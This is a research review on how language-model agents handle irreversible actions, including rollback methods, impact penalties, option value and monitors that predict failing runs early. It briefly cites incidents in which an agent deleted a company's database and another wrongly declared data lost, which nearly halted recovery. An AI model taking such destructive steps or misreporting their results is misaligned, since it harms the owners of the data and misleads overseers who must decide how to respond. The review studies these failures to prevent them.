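A language-model agent usually acts through tools, so developers can classify the tools in advance. *Revisable by Design* uses four classes:

| Class | Effect on the outside world | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | None | Reading a file |
| Reversible | An exact undo exists | Creating a file, then deleting it |
| Compensable | A remedy exists at some cost | Booking a ticket, then cancelling for a fee |
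| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or its cost is prohibitive | Deleting the only copy of some data |

Whether an action is reversible can change with the situation. For example, a deletion can become irreversible when a backup expires. A permanent label on the delete command will therefore sometimes be wrong, so the agent needs to check the backup just before it acts.

*Revisable by Design* also defines a task's reversibility ratio as the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible. If six of eight tools are, the ratio is 0.75. The paper infers that at least a quarter of the actions in a run will be difficult or impossible to undo, but this follows only if the agent uses all its tools equally often. An agent with one dangerous tool among twenty could use that tool at every step.

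The paper distinguishes the agent's context, meaning what it has read and reasoned so far, from the world outside. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier step, but it can restore the world only if the agent's actions can be undone. In the matplotlib run that Shen and colleagues studied, only the agent's reasoning had gone wrong, so cutting the context back by one step would have restored a fair chance of success. After the PocketOS deletion, cutting the context back would have erased the agent's record of deleting the database without bringing it back.

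In the paper's experiments, a simulated user changed their request halfway through a task, so that it conflicted with something the agent had already done. One method undid only the work from the first conflicting action onwards, and another undid everything and started again. A language model rated the results 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, which was not a clear difference, but the selective method discarded 0.78 completed steps per run and the full restart discarded 11.41. Agents that carried on with the new request without undoing anything scored 2.78. The tools were simulated, so the results don't show how often actions taken with real tools can be undone.

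### Checkpoints and what they can restore

*Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) has an agent keep a stack of goals and return to a higher goal when a lower one fails. Returning to a higher goal changes the plan but doesn't undo earlier actions, so the agent replans from the situation those actions produced. The method raised success by up to 22.07 percentage points over a standard agent on AppWorld, a set of interactive coding tasks, and by up to 10.45 points on simulated household tasks.

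After repeated failures, the agent picks one of four explanations. One is "unrecoverable", which means only that the current approach can't progress. The agent marks that approach as failed and returns to the goal above. If it is already at the top goal, it keeps the original task and makes another plan. None of the four explanations covers a task that can no longer be completed.

A checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state, can restore some of the outside world as well. Restoring it may still be a mistake, as the file experiments by Waghmare and Sufi showed. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that proposes meeting times and then sends invitations. If the agent used an outdated calendar, the software can easily restore the state before the proposal. But the invitations have already gone out, and the new proposal may not include the time stated in them.

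DART checks whether later work has already used the output it is about to undo. If so, it blocks the partial restoration and reruns the whole task. It recovered correctly in every such test case, including one where the built-in restore function of LangGraph (a popular framework for building agents) failed. An audit across five domains found no unsafe restorations. DART works only when the failure produces a visible error, and people have to define in advance where each part of a task begins and ends.

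Yang and colleagues describe rerunning the whole task as always safe but wasteful. Calling it always safe seems too strong, because in their own example a rerun could send everybody a second invitation while the first is still in their calendars.

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, found another way a successful restoration can mislead. Suppose an agent saves an approved version of a document and later saves an experimental edit that fails a required check. After a crash, it restores the newer version perfectly, repairs it and completes the task. Both the restoration and the final document look correct, although the rules did not allow the agent to start from that version. Zhang and Liu demonstrated the problem in 4 deterministic and 20 paired tests with files. Because the researchers supplied the rules, the tests show that software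 can follow such rules but don't address how to decide which saved versions to trust.

### When an irreversible action is the right one

Krakovna and colleagues argue for penalising irreversible actions rather than banning them outright, because some tasks require them. For example, an agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. With a penalty, the agent can still break them if the reward for the omelette is large enough.

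Suppose breaking the eggs and breaking a vase each give d = 0.5. Making the omelette earns 10, and walking through the vase saves 1. The agent will spare the vase if 0.5β is more than 1 and make the omelette if 0.5β is less than 10, so any β between 2 and 20 produces the right behaviour in both cases.

The measure of irreversibility is the same for the eggs and the vase, so the agent can tell them apart only by their rewards. If the reward for the shortcut were also 10, no value of β would protect the vase while allowing the omelette. A rule that rejects every action with a low reversibility estimate would forbid both making the omelette and sending the shop's staff a correct email about maintenance.

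### Reversible steps that use up a deadline

*PACE* (2026), a paper on when agents should plan, uses a sliding-tile puzzle as one of its tests. The player can reverse every move, so a mistake wastes moves but never makes the puzzle unsolvable. If the number of moves is limited, however, a player can lose without making an irreversible move.

A precedence estimate would give each move a value near 0.5, because either arrangement could come first. *Revisable by Design* leaves time and computation out of the state, because they are used up whatever the agent decides to undo. Leaving them out makes sense when choosing what to undo, but a run can still fail because it has no steps left.

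Adding the remaining steps to the state doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the agent has 10 steps left and needs 6 correct moves. After one wrong move it has 9 steps and needs 7 moves, and after a second it has 8 steps and needs all 8. The puzzle would also have been solvable if the agent had done nothing at either step, so relative reachability with γ = 1 gives no penalty for losing access to the solution. A third wrong move makes the puzzle impossible, but so would doing nothing. The agent can no longer finish in time, yet it was not penalised at any step for losing the solution.

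With γ below 1, moving further from the solution carries a small penalty, but the penalty does not depend on the deadline. Directly estimating the chance of finishing within the remaining steps, as Shen and colleagues did with repeated restarts, would capture the danger of missing the deadline.

### Inside a dead end

A penalty for newly lost options has an upper limit, because an agent can lose only the options it still has. In the formula for relative reachability, max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0) can't be greater than R(b; x). Averaging over all states gives:

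0 ≤ d(s; b) ≤ (1/|S|) × Σ R(b; x)

With the stepwise baseline, b is the state that would follow if the agent did nothing now. The right-hand side is therefore the average reachability the agent would still have, so the largest possible penalty falls towards zero as the agent's options disappear.

AUP instead divides the penalty by what the agent can still achieve. Suppose each of its extra goals is to reach one of the 16 states in the room with three vases, and the agent breaks the vases one at a time. The table also includes the simple check of whether the agent can return to its starting state.

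| Action | Relative reachability | AUP before multiplying by λ | No way back to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the first vase | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Break the second vase | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Break the third vase | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Walk around afterwards | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so the relative reachability penalty also halves each time. AUP's penalty stays the same as long as there are options left to lose, and is zero once no action can change the remaining options. If nothing is achievable, AUP's formula divides zero by zero, so Turner and colleagues require the denominator to be positive. The penalty for having no way back to the start stays at 1 whatever the agent does. In the sushi test, where the starting state was always out of reach, Krakovna and colleagues found that this constant penalty had the same effect as no penalty.

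These penalties therefore discourage an agent from entering a bad state but give it little guidance once it is there. The reward that Xie and colleagues assign to stuck states has the same limitation, because every action in a stuck state leads to the same endless series of low rewards. A dead-end value doesn't rank the actions in such a state either, but it can at least identify the state as a dead end.

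Even when an agent can no longer complete its task, it can still do further damage. After the shop's customer records are gone, the agent could still delete the order history, and both relative reachability and AUP could penalise this. But neither measure gives it a reason to tell the owner at once instead of filling the tables with invented customers, since it could delete those later. That choice depends on how much harm each action does, which a count of remaining options doesn't measure.

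### What it is worth to keep an option open

Relative reachability gives every lost state the same weight, although losing a customer database matters more than losing a temporary file. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that people could supply the weights. Economists can calculate what an option is worth to a decision-maker who is uncertain but expects to learn more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed this idea, now called quasi-option value.

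The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that a country can either preserve or turn into farmland. The farmland's value is known, but the forest's is uncertain. If the country preserves the forest now, it can still clear the land later, but it can't get the forest back after clearing it.

The shop's agent faces a similar decision if it has finished the move and wants to delete the old customer table. Suppose the freed storage is worth 10 today and 10 tomorrow. There is a 10% chance that the new table has a hidden fault, in which case having the old one tomorrow is worth 150. An overnight check will reveal any fault.

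| Decision | Today | Tomorrow | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Keep the old table for good | 0 | 0.1 × 150 = 15 | 15 |
| Wait for the check, then decide | 0 | 0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 10 = 24 | 24 |

Deleting the old table now has an expected value of 20 and keeping it for good has an expected value of 15, so an agent that compares only these two options would delete it. Waiting for the check has an expected value of 24, because the agent can then keep the table if the check finds a fault and delete it otherwise. The quasi-option value is the gain from waiting over the better of the two immediate commitments, 24 − 20 = 4. The calculation uses only expected values, so it doesn't assume risk aversion.

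Waiting is the best choice here whenever the chance of a fault is above about 7%. If the agent could not wait, it would keep the old table only if the chance were above about 13%. A chance between these two figures therefore justifies waiting but not a permanent decision to keep the table.

Waiting is better than deleting the table now only if the agent runs a check and the check is reliable enough. Without a check, the agent would give up a day's storage and learn nothing. Waiting until tomorrow would then be worth at most 15, so the agent should delete the table now, which is worth 20. If the check never raises a false alarm but catches only a share q of the faults, waiting and following its result is worth 10 + 14q, which exceeds 20 only if q is above about 71%.

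In more complex decisions, the case for waiting can fail. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favours caution more widely than economists had recognised, but not when the decision-maker is very unwilling to trade benefits at one time for benefits at another. The size of the effect also varies. The OECD summarises a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than estimating the forests' ordinary benefits correctly. For an agent, too, a bad estimate of the damage could easily matter more than a careful calculation of the option value.

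Waiting can also cause irreversible damage. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where a delay may avoid wasted spending but allows further warming. In the unfinished database move, more parcels go to the wrong houses while the agent waits. If one more day of this did harm worth more than 4 in the example, the harm would outweigh the quasi-option value of waiting.

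## How early can a failing run be recognised in language-model agents?

Waiting for more evidence helps only if the evidence arrives while the run can still be saved. Researchers can find out when a run became unrecoverable by continuing copies of it from different steps. They can then check whether a person, an AI judge or an automatic monitor would have noticed the problem in time.

### Measuring the chance of success at each step

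Shen and colleagues did this for two coding agents on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One agent used Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, and the other used a related model with 9 billion. For each failed run, they estimated the prefix value, the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from a given step with the steps it has left:

V(hₜ) = P(success | hₜ, B − t steps left)

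Here hₜ is everything the agent has done and seen in its first t steps, and B is the limit of 100 steps. The procedure works as follows:

1. Start a fresh copy of the original environment and repeat the agent's recorded commands, checking after each one that the output and the changed files match the record.
2. Save the environment every five steps up to step 50 and every ten steps after that, and let the agent continue eight times from each saved copy.
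3. Where the success rate falls by at least 0.25 between neighbouring copies, test the steps in between until the fall lies between two consecutive steps.
4. Raise the number of continuations to 32 on both sides of the largest fall.

The researchers tried to repeat 94 runs. They found that 24 did not match the record, usually because a command printed something random, and dropped them. The final sets contained 47 failed runs by the larger agent and 60 by the smaller one. Tracing one of the larger agent's runs took 331 continuations on average.

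### Cliffs and erosion

The drop in value at step t is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ), and the decisive step is the one with the largest drop. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if the largest drop makes up at least half of the total loss, and erosion otherwise. For example, a run whose value falls from 0.6 to 0.5, then to 0.1 and then to 0 is a cliff, because the largest drop is 0.4 out of a total of 0.6. If the value falls from 0.6 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0, each drop is a third of the total, so the failure is erosion.

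The matplotlib run was a cliff, in which the agent's chance of success dropped suddenly at step 6 when its reasoning turned to the wrong part of the code. In a run on the algebra library sympy, the agent succeeded in six of eight continuations from step 5, but its chance of success eroded over the next twenty steps as it pursued a wrong idea about the source of an invalid number. It passed the point of no return at step 28.

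Erosion was more common than cliffs, with 30 cases to 17 for the larger agent and 40 to 20 for the smaller one. The decisive step came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the larger agent's runs and 27% through the smaller agent's. In 35 of the larger agent's 47 runs, it came no later than the first edit to the code.

The point of no return came a median of six steps after the decisive step, although the gap was about 30 steps or more in a quarter of the runs. A warning at the decisive step would therefore usually give little lead time. The kind of action also does little to identify the decisive step, because the agent was reading files or output in 81% of decisive steps and 75% of all steps.

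These positions are estimates, and the decisive step is hard to locate. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. In four of the 47 real runs, the estimated decisive step comes after the point of no return. The paper describes the point of no return as more robust because it has to pass a statistical test.

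### What "certified" means

To certify that a run's chance of success is below 15%, Shen and colleagues use the one-sided 95% Wilson bound, which takes a simple form when all n continuations fail:

upper bound = z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.645

Since z² is about 2.706, 24 failures in a row give 2.706 / 26.706, or about 0.10, which passes the test. A single success among the 24 pushes the bound above 0.15. Getting the bound below 1% takes 268 failures in a row, because 2.706 / 270.706 is just under 0.01. (A two-sided exact interval, like the one for the German patients, needs almost 370.)

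A certified run can therefore still have a real chance of success. If the agent would succeed 5% of the time from some state, there is about a 29% chance (0.95²⁴) that all 24 continuations will fail. A 5% chance may be negligible when the agent can easily restart a coding exercise, but not when it is the last chance to save a customer database.

The certificate also applies only to one agent with one budget, and it is subject to chance. Three of the failed runs were attempts at the same Django task, so they began in the same state. The procedure certified one of them as lost from the start and the other two only from steps 2 and 15. The agent had solved this task in at least two of its eight original attempts. A true success rate of around 10% could explain all these results.

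### Where judges see the first mistake

A cheaper way to locate a failure is to have a person or a model read the record and mark the first mistake. Shen and colleagues had four OpenAI models do this for the 47 failed runs and ten successful ones. A person with a background in software engineering labelled 30 of the failed runs and the same ten successful ones, without knowing how any had ended. The researchers then measured the prefix value just before and just after the marked steps.

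| Judge | Found no mistake in a failed run | Found a mistake in a successful run | Marked steps with no drop in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 47 | 4 of 10 | 21 of 36 |
| OpenAI o3 | 13 of 47 | 3 of 10 | 26 of 34 |
| Human | 7 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 tested |

The four models marked 162 steps in total, and the agent's chance of success did not drop at 107 of them (66%). Only seven of the marked steps were decisive, and 43 came after the point of no return. Ten of the human's 23 marks also came after that point.

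In one run on the Python library requests, for example, the agent decided at step 24 that a security fix in Python explained a proxy failure, and at step 25 it wrote a script to test the idea. Its success rate fell from 6 of 16 continuations to 2 of 24. The two GPT-6 models marked step 24, close to the drop. GPT-5.5 and o3 marked step 35, when the agent put its wrong idea into the code. That was six steps after the point of no return.

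The test may have missed damage done by some of the marked steps. It used only 16 continuations on each side, which according to the paper can just about detect a drop of 0.3. But only four of the 95 different steps tested showed a drop of 0.2 or more, so large losses were clearly rare.

A step can also be a serious mistake without causing a large drop, because the prefix value already allows for the agent's habits. Suppose an agent makes the same wrong assumption in 95% of its attempts at a task and succeeds in the other 5%. Its chance of success is 5% just before the assumption and zero just after it, so the drop is only 0.05. A judge who marks that step is right about the error, and the label would be useful to a developer retraining the agent, but it doesn't help to identify when this run became worse than the agent's other attempts.

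### Restarting from the measured point

Shen and colleagues also define a restart point, the first step at which starting over with the remaining steps would have a success probability at least 0.10 higher than continuing. They calculate that restarting there would raise the larger agent's success rate on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the decisive step would raise it to 0.56, and restarting at the certified point of no return would raise it to 0.53. Restarting wherever a judge marked a mistake would lower it by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because the judges also marked mistakes in runs that were going to succeed.

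The calculation favours the measured points because it assumes they never trigger a restart in a run that would have succeeded. The researchers ran 240 real restarts to check the value of a fresh start. Of these, 39% succeeded, compared with a predicted 45% and an estimated 26% for continuing. The smaller agent gained only 0.05 from restarting at the restart point, because its fresh attempts usually failed too.

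A fresh start also gave the agent untouched code, but an agent that has damaged a live database can't start again with an undamaged one. Nobody can run hundreds of continuations every time an agent might be failing, so a practical warning has to come from a signal in the run itself that takes less compute to obtain.

### Two conflicting results on early warnings

Researchers usually judge such signals by the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the sepsis studies. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half.

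Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested how well a model's uncertainty predicts failure. Five models answered difficult research questions by searching the web, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100 at each step. The researchers also calculated four measures from the probabilities the models gave to each token. None of these measures had a mean AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a run, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through. The AUROC for stated confidence then rose to 0.85 at the final step. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62.

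Li and colleagues attribute this to path switching, in which an agent drops one line of search and starts another. An agent's confidence in a search it later abandons is unlikely to predict its final answer. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 87% of runs contained a detectable switch, and the average was 8.5 switches per run. Confidence became more informative after the last switch, but the agent also had more evidence by then, so switching may not be the whole explanation.

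Confidence was a better early signal on command-line tasks, where actions change files and early mistakes persist. For three of the models, confidence halfway through a run separated failing from successful runs with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78. This is encouraging because early warnings matter most when mistakes persist.

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, report much earlier detection in simulated customer service. Their method gives each step a score based on four warning signs:

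- surprising word choices
- repetition
- a mismatch between an action and the tool's response
- a mismatch between the agent's message and the user's reply

The step's risk is the highest of the four weighted values, and the run's overall score depends mainly on its worst steps. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the method flagged 68% of failed runs in airline tasks and 97% in both retail and telecoms within the first fifth of the conversation. With GPT-4.1 mini, it flagged 72% of failed retail runs that early.

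These percentages count only failed runs, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate. Without one, such figures can be misleading, since a monitor that flagged every run at the first step would score 100%. In Li and colleagues' data, for example, a confidence threshold of 90 caught 96% of failures halfway through a run, but only 64% of the runs it flagged went on to fail, barely more than the 62% failure rate overall. These averages imply that it also flagged nearly nine in ten successful runs.

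*TRACER*'s AUROC for complete runs, which was 0.673 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on retail tasks, suggests that its early alarms may have a similar problem. Suppose a threshold on the whole-conversation score catches 97.3% of failures and wrongly flags a share f of successes. Every unflagged success then ranks below every flagged failure, so the AUROC must be at least 0.973 × (1 − f). Since the AUROC is 0.673, f must be at least 31%. The early alarm uses scores for single steps, so its false-alarm rate could be lower, but only if it separates failures from successes better than the whole-conversation score does.

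The two studies therefore conflict less than their main claims suggest. Tayebati and colleagues show that their warning signs usually appear early in failed runs, but not that these signs are rare early in successful runs. Both studies also measure time as a fraction of the finished run, which a monitor can't calculate while the agent is still working.

### Hard tasks and bad runs

A predictor can also get a high AUROC without detecting that anything has gone wrong in a run. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two Django tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved the easy task nine times and the hard task once. A predictor could ignore the runs and still get a high AUROC by giving every attempt at the easy task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task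 a risk of 0.9.

Ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure is from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair the tasks are reversed, so it ranks them wrongly. The remaining 18 pairs are attempts at the same task, so they tie, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, yet the predictor can't distinguish any failed attempt from a successful attempt at the same task.

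Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues separate the two abilities with this formula:

A_pool = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross

A_pool is the usual AUROC over all runs. A_within compares only runs by the same model on the same task, A_cross compares all other pairs of runs, and w is the share of pairs with the same model and task. In the study's data, w was less than 0.0007, so if A_within rose from 0.5 to a perfect 1 and nothing else changed, A_pool would rise by less than 0.0004. The usual AUROC therefore barely measures the ability a monitor needs to judge a run in progress.

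The table shows their results for about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama models. The last row is for a predictor that uses each model's failure rate on each task but no information from the run itself.

| Information available | AUROC over all runs | AUROC within the same task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
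| Failure rate only | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Most of the early predictive power disappears when runs of the same task are compared, though prediction improves as the runs continue. In another 67,000 runs by a stronger model, however, the within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.50, which is chance level, from two to twenty turns. Existing monitors that the researchers rebuilt or downloaded did no better early on, scoring roughly 0.45 to 0.57.

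Failures were easier to predict in weaker agents. Across 17 models, the AUROC within the same task was 0.83 for the weakest but only 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. This is only a correlation, since the models also differ in other ways, but it suggests that monitors tested on weak agents may become less useful as agents improve.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for coding agents. Across all runs, a score for task difficulty had an AUROC of 0.92, while predictors that used the run itself reached only 0.62 to 0.63. When different models attempted the same task, knowing which model was running gave 0.72, compared with 0.60 to 0.61 for the predictors. Once the model was known, the predictors added nothing.

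Data from Shen and colleagues help explain why task difficulty matters most. Their larger agent solved 77 of the 150 tasks in all eight attempts and failed all eight on another 28. It solved only 21 tasks between two and six times. So on most tasks, the outcome depended very little on what happened in a particular run.

On those 21 tasks, however, the run mattered a great deal. The agent could solve them, but after an early wrong turn it repeatedly failed when the run was continued from that point. Something in the run's history made failure likely, but monitors given the same history mostly fail to detect it. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a method that compares a run with a few finished attempts at the same task, some successful and some not. This addresses the right question, but someone must already have run the task several times.

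### Signals inside the model

A monitor can also use the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while producing text. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict failure from these states. They tested three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in a crafting game and a simulated online shop. In the crafting game, the probes' AUROC was already 0.86 for one model and 0.81 for another after the first round. In the shop, the AUROC for one model rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third.

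The system checks the probe's score after each of the first six rounds and stops the run if the risk is above that round's threshold. Mistakes can add up over repeated checks. If two checks each let through 98% of the runs that would succeed, between 96% and 98% will pass both, depending on whether the checks stop the same runs. Ruan and colleagues therefore choose the six thresholds together. They reduced the amount of generated text by 25% to 60% when they aimed to keep 90% of successful runs, and by 14% to 45% when they aimed to keep 95%.

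These results are much better than those of monitors that use an agent's visible behaviour, but the probes may also be detecting hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on two larger coding models and found an average AUROC of only 0.51 between runs of the same task. Across all tasks, three simple measures of the run's length so far did better than the probes.

The two studies used different models and tasks, so the second doesn't refute the first. Ruan and colleagues put all of a task's runs in either the training set or the test set. This prevents a probe from relying on memorised tasks, but the probe could still rely on signs that a new task is hard. They ran each crafting task eight times, so their data could be used to measure how well the probes separate failing from successful attempts at the same task.

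Showing that a monitor rarely stops a good run takes many successful test runs. If the monitor stops none of n such runs, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of good runs it leaves alone is 0.05^(1/n). Reaching a bound of 98% requires 149 successful runs, and 99% requires 299.

### Stopping and restarting runs early

Even a weak signal can save computing time if the monitor uses little computing time itself. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to predict failure from the task description and the agent's last eight steps. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained monitors more than ten times as large, which receive only the last three steps. They check the run at step 5 and every three steps after that. At step 5, their AUROC was about 0.64 with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent.

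| Monitor and agent | Successful runs stopped | Failed runs stopped | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B | about 5% | 30.5% | 20.4% of tokens |
| Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | about 5% | 22.7% | 16.0% of tokens |
| Liang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna, SWE-bench Verified | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.5% of cost per solved task |
| Liang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench Verified | 0% | 0% | none |

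The savings in the last column aren't directly comparable, because only the cost per solved task accounts for runs that would have succeeded if the monitor hadn't stopped them. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stopping runs at the fifth turn lowered this cost only if the AUROC within the same task reached about 0.84 to 0.93, far above what early monitors achieve.

Liang and colleagues set their threshold so that the monitor would stop at most 5% of successful runs in their calibration data. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks, the same threshold stopped 27.8% of GPT-5.6 Luna's successful runs, although the cost per solved task still fell by 24.2%. A false-alarm rate measured on one set of tasks may therefore be badly wrong for another.

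Task difficulty probably also affects these results. When Wang and colleagues removed the agent's recent steps from the monitor's input, it still caught 22.8% of Qwen3.6-27B's failures at the 5% setting, down from 30.5%. It presumably relied on the task's difficulty and how long the run had lasted. However, their training included pairs of successful and failed runs on the same task, which should help the monitor learn more than difficulty.

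Wang and colleagues also tried restarting the runs that their monitor stopped. At a looser threshold, where about a quarter of successful runs are stopped, the monitor would stop about 39 of every 100 runs by Qwen3.6-27B. About 23 of these would have failed and 16 would have succeeded. Restarting all 39 from scratch turned between four and five of the failures into successes, but about as many of the successes into failures, so the success rate rose only from 66.6% to 66.8%.

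Restarting worked better when the new run could inspect the stopped run's code edits and choose whether to use them, but couldn't see its reasoning. This rescued between six and seven failures and lost only one or two successes, raising the success rate to 71.8%. The restarts used 44% more tokens than the original runs. The improvement fits the matplotlib run, in which only the reasoning had gone wrong.

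Wang and colleagues' monitor raises no alarm in the first 20 steps because early scores were too noisy. Shen and colleagues used the same model, basic agent software and benchmark, and found that 14 of their 47 failed runs had passed the point of no return by step 20. A warning after step 20 could still save computing time in those runs, but it would come too late for the agent to recover by carrying on.

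## When is a warning worth more than a correction?

An early warning about a failing run is often wrong, and a late one may arrive when nobody can save the run. If somebody knows the right next action, a correction is better than either warning because the agent can take that action. But a warning requires less knowledge, since somebody only has to recognise that the run is in danger. Whoever receives the warning can then look for a way to save the run, perhaps with options the agent doesn't have.

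### Comparing early and late warnings

Let L be the loss if the run fails, and p the probability that the run is heading for the point of no return if nobody intervenes. Let r be the share of the loss that a response could still prevent. It may be close to 1 at the start of a run, and it falls to zero at the point of no return. If an interruption costs c, a warning pays when:

p × r × L > c

Suppose an agent moves the customer records of many similar shops to a new table layout. A failed move costs 1,000 and an interruption costs 50. At step 5, a monitor flags 100 runs, of which 30 are heading for failure. As it collects more evidence, it clears 50 of the 70 healthy runs by step 20 and 68 by step 40. The table shows what the developer would gain by interrupting every run still flagged at each step.

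| Time of warning | Runs flagged | p | r | Net gain per flagged run | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | 100 | 30% | 0.9 | 220 | 22,000 |
| Step 20 | 50 | 60% | 0.4 | 190 | 9,500 |
| Step 40 | 32 | 94% | 0.05 | −3 | −100 |

The warning at step 5 is worth the most, even though it is wrong 70% of the time. By step 40 a warning is nearly certain to be right, but responding can prevent only 50 of the loss of 1,000. The interruption itself causes a loss of 50, so responding would bring no gain even if the warning were certain to be right.

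Waiting makes sense if interruptions are expensive and the evidence improves quickly. Suppose the monitor could pick out exactly the 30 failing runs at step 20. Interrupting them would prevent a loss of 12,000 and cost 30c, whereas interrupting all 100 runs at step 5 would prevent a loss of 27,000 and cost 100c. Waiting is better only if c is above about 214.

The benefit of a warning depends on r at the moment somebody acts. If the monitor raises the alarm at step 5 but nobody reads it until step 20, the response prevents 40% of the loss instead of 90%. In the coding runs that Shen and colleagues traced, the point of no return came a median of six steps after the decisive step. Few people could read the log and respond that quickly, so a useful warning would usually have to pause the agent automatically.

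### What a late warning can still prevent

After the point of no return, a warning can't save the original task, but it may limit further damage. If D is the further damage that will follow unless somebody steps in, and s is the share of it that a response could prevent, the condition becomes:

p × (r × L + s × D) > c

Suppose the customer records are gone, so r is 0 and p is 1. The shop will lose another 600 by sending parcels to the wrong houses until somebody notices. A warning that prevents half of that loss is worth 300, or 250 after subtracting the 50 that the interruption costs, even though it recovers no records.

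A late warning also lets other people make decisions with accurate information. The shop's owner could stop taking orders, tell customers or ask the hosting company about backups. The hosting company may be able to recover data that the agent can't, as happened when PocketOS reached Railway, so a late warning should report what happened without declaring the data lost for good. Replit's agent did declare data lost, which nearly stopped the search for a way to recover it.

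### Do warnings save patients?

Researchers have tested hospital warnings in large randomised trials, so hospitals offer better evidence than AI agents on whether warnings change outcomes. A system can predict deaths well without preventing any. Dead-end Discovery's flags, for example, came from old records, so no doctor acted on them.

One of the most encouraging results comes from CONCERN, a system that estimates every hour whether a hospital patient is getting worse. It looks for evidence that nurses are worried, such as extra checks or vital signs taken in the middle of the night, and shows staff a green, yellow or red score. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, CONCERN detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods.

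The year-long trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, randomly assigned 74 units in two health systems to use the scores or continue usual care. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with the scores and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Liu's summary of the trial gives an adjusted hazard ratio of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78), which means that a patient's risk of dying at any given moment was about 36% lower in the units with the scores.

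CONCERN does not recommend a treatment, so staff had to find out what was wrong and decide what to do. Patients in the units with the scores were about 25% more likely to move to intensive care, probably because staff recognised problems sooner. The scores also caused little interruption. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher, explains that the score was built into the patient's chart and staff didn't have to stop and acknowledge it. She adds that charting habits vary between hospitals and even between nurses on the same unit, so the system may not work as well elsewhere.

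The trial first reported a length-of-stay ratio of 0.91 compared with usual care. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected ratio as 0.96, a much smaller reduction, but still describes the risk of death as lower.

A second large trial, SCREEN, is harder to interpret. Critical Care Reviews describes how five hospitals in Saudi Arabia warned of possible sepsis using a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. The rule ran silently on every ward at first, and the researchers then made its alerts visible on one group of wards after another, in random order. The death rate was slightly higher in the periods with visible alerts, but these periods came later, when the share of patients who had COVID-19 on admission was more than twice as high. After adjusting for time and other differences,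 the researchers found a 15% lower risk of death with visible alerts. The evidence for a benefit therefore depends on whether the adjustment correctly accounted for the pandemic.

A third trial, reported in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, avoids this problem because it randomised individual patients. An AI system read patients' electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and warned the doctor if the risk of death was high. The reduction in deaths occurred mainly among patients whose ECGs the system had classified as high risk (hazard ratio 0.69). This is the pattern to expect if the warnings caused the improvement.

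| Trial | What the researchers randomised | Cases | Deaths with warnings | Deaths without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | Hospital units | 60,893 | 0.55% | 0.95% |
| SCREEN | The order in which wards got visible alerts | 60,055 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| ECG warnings | Individual patients | 15,965 | 3.6% | 4.3% |

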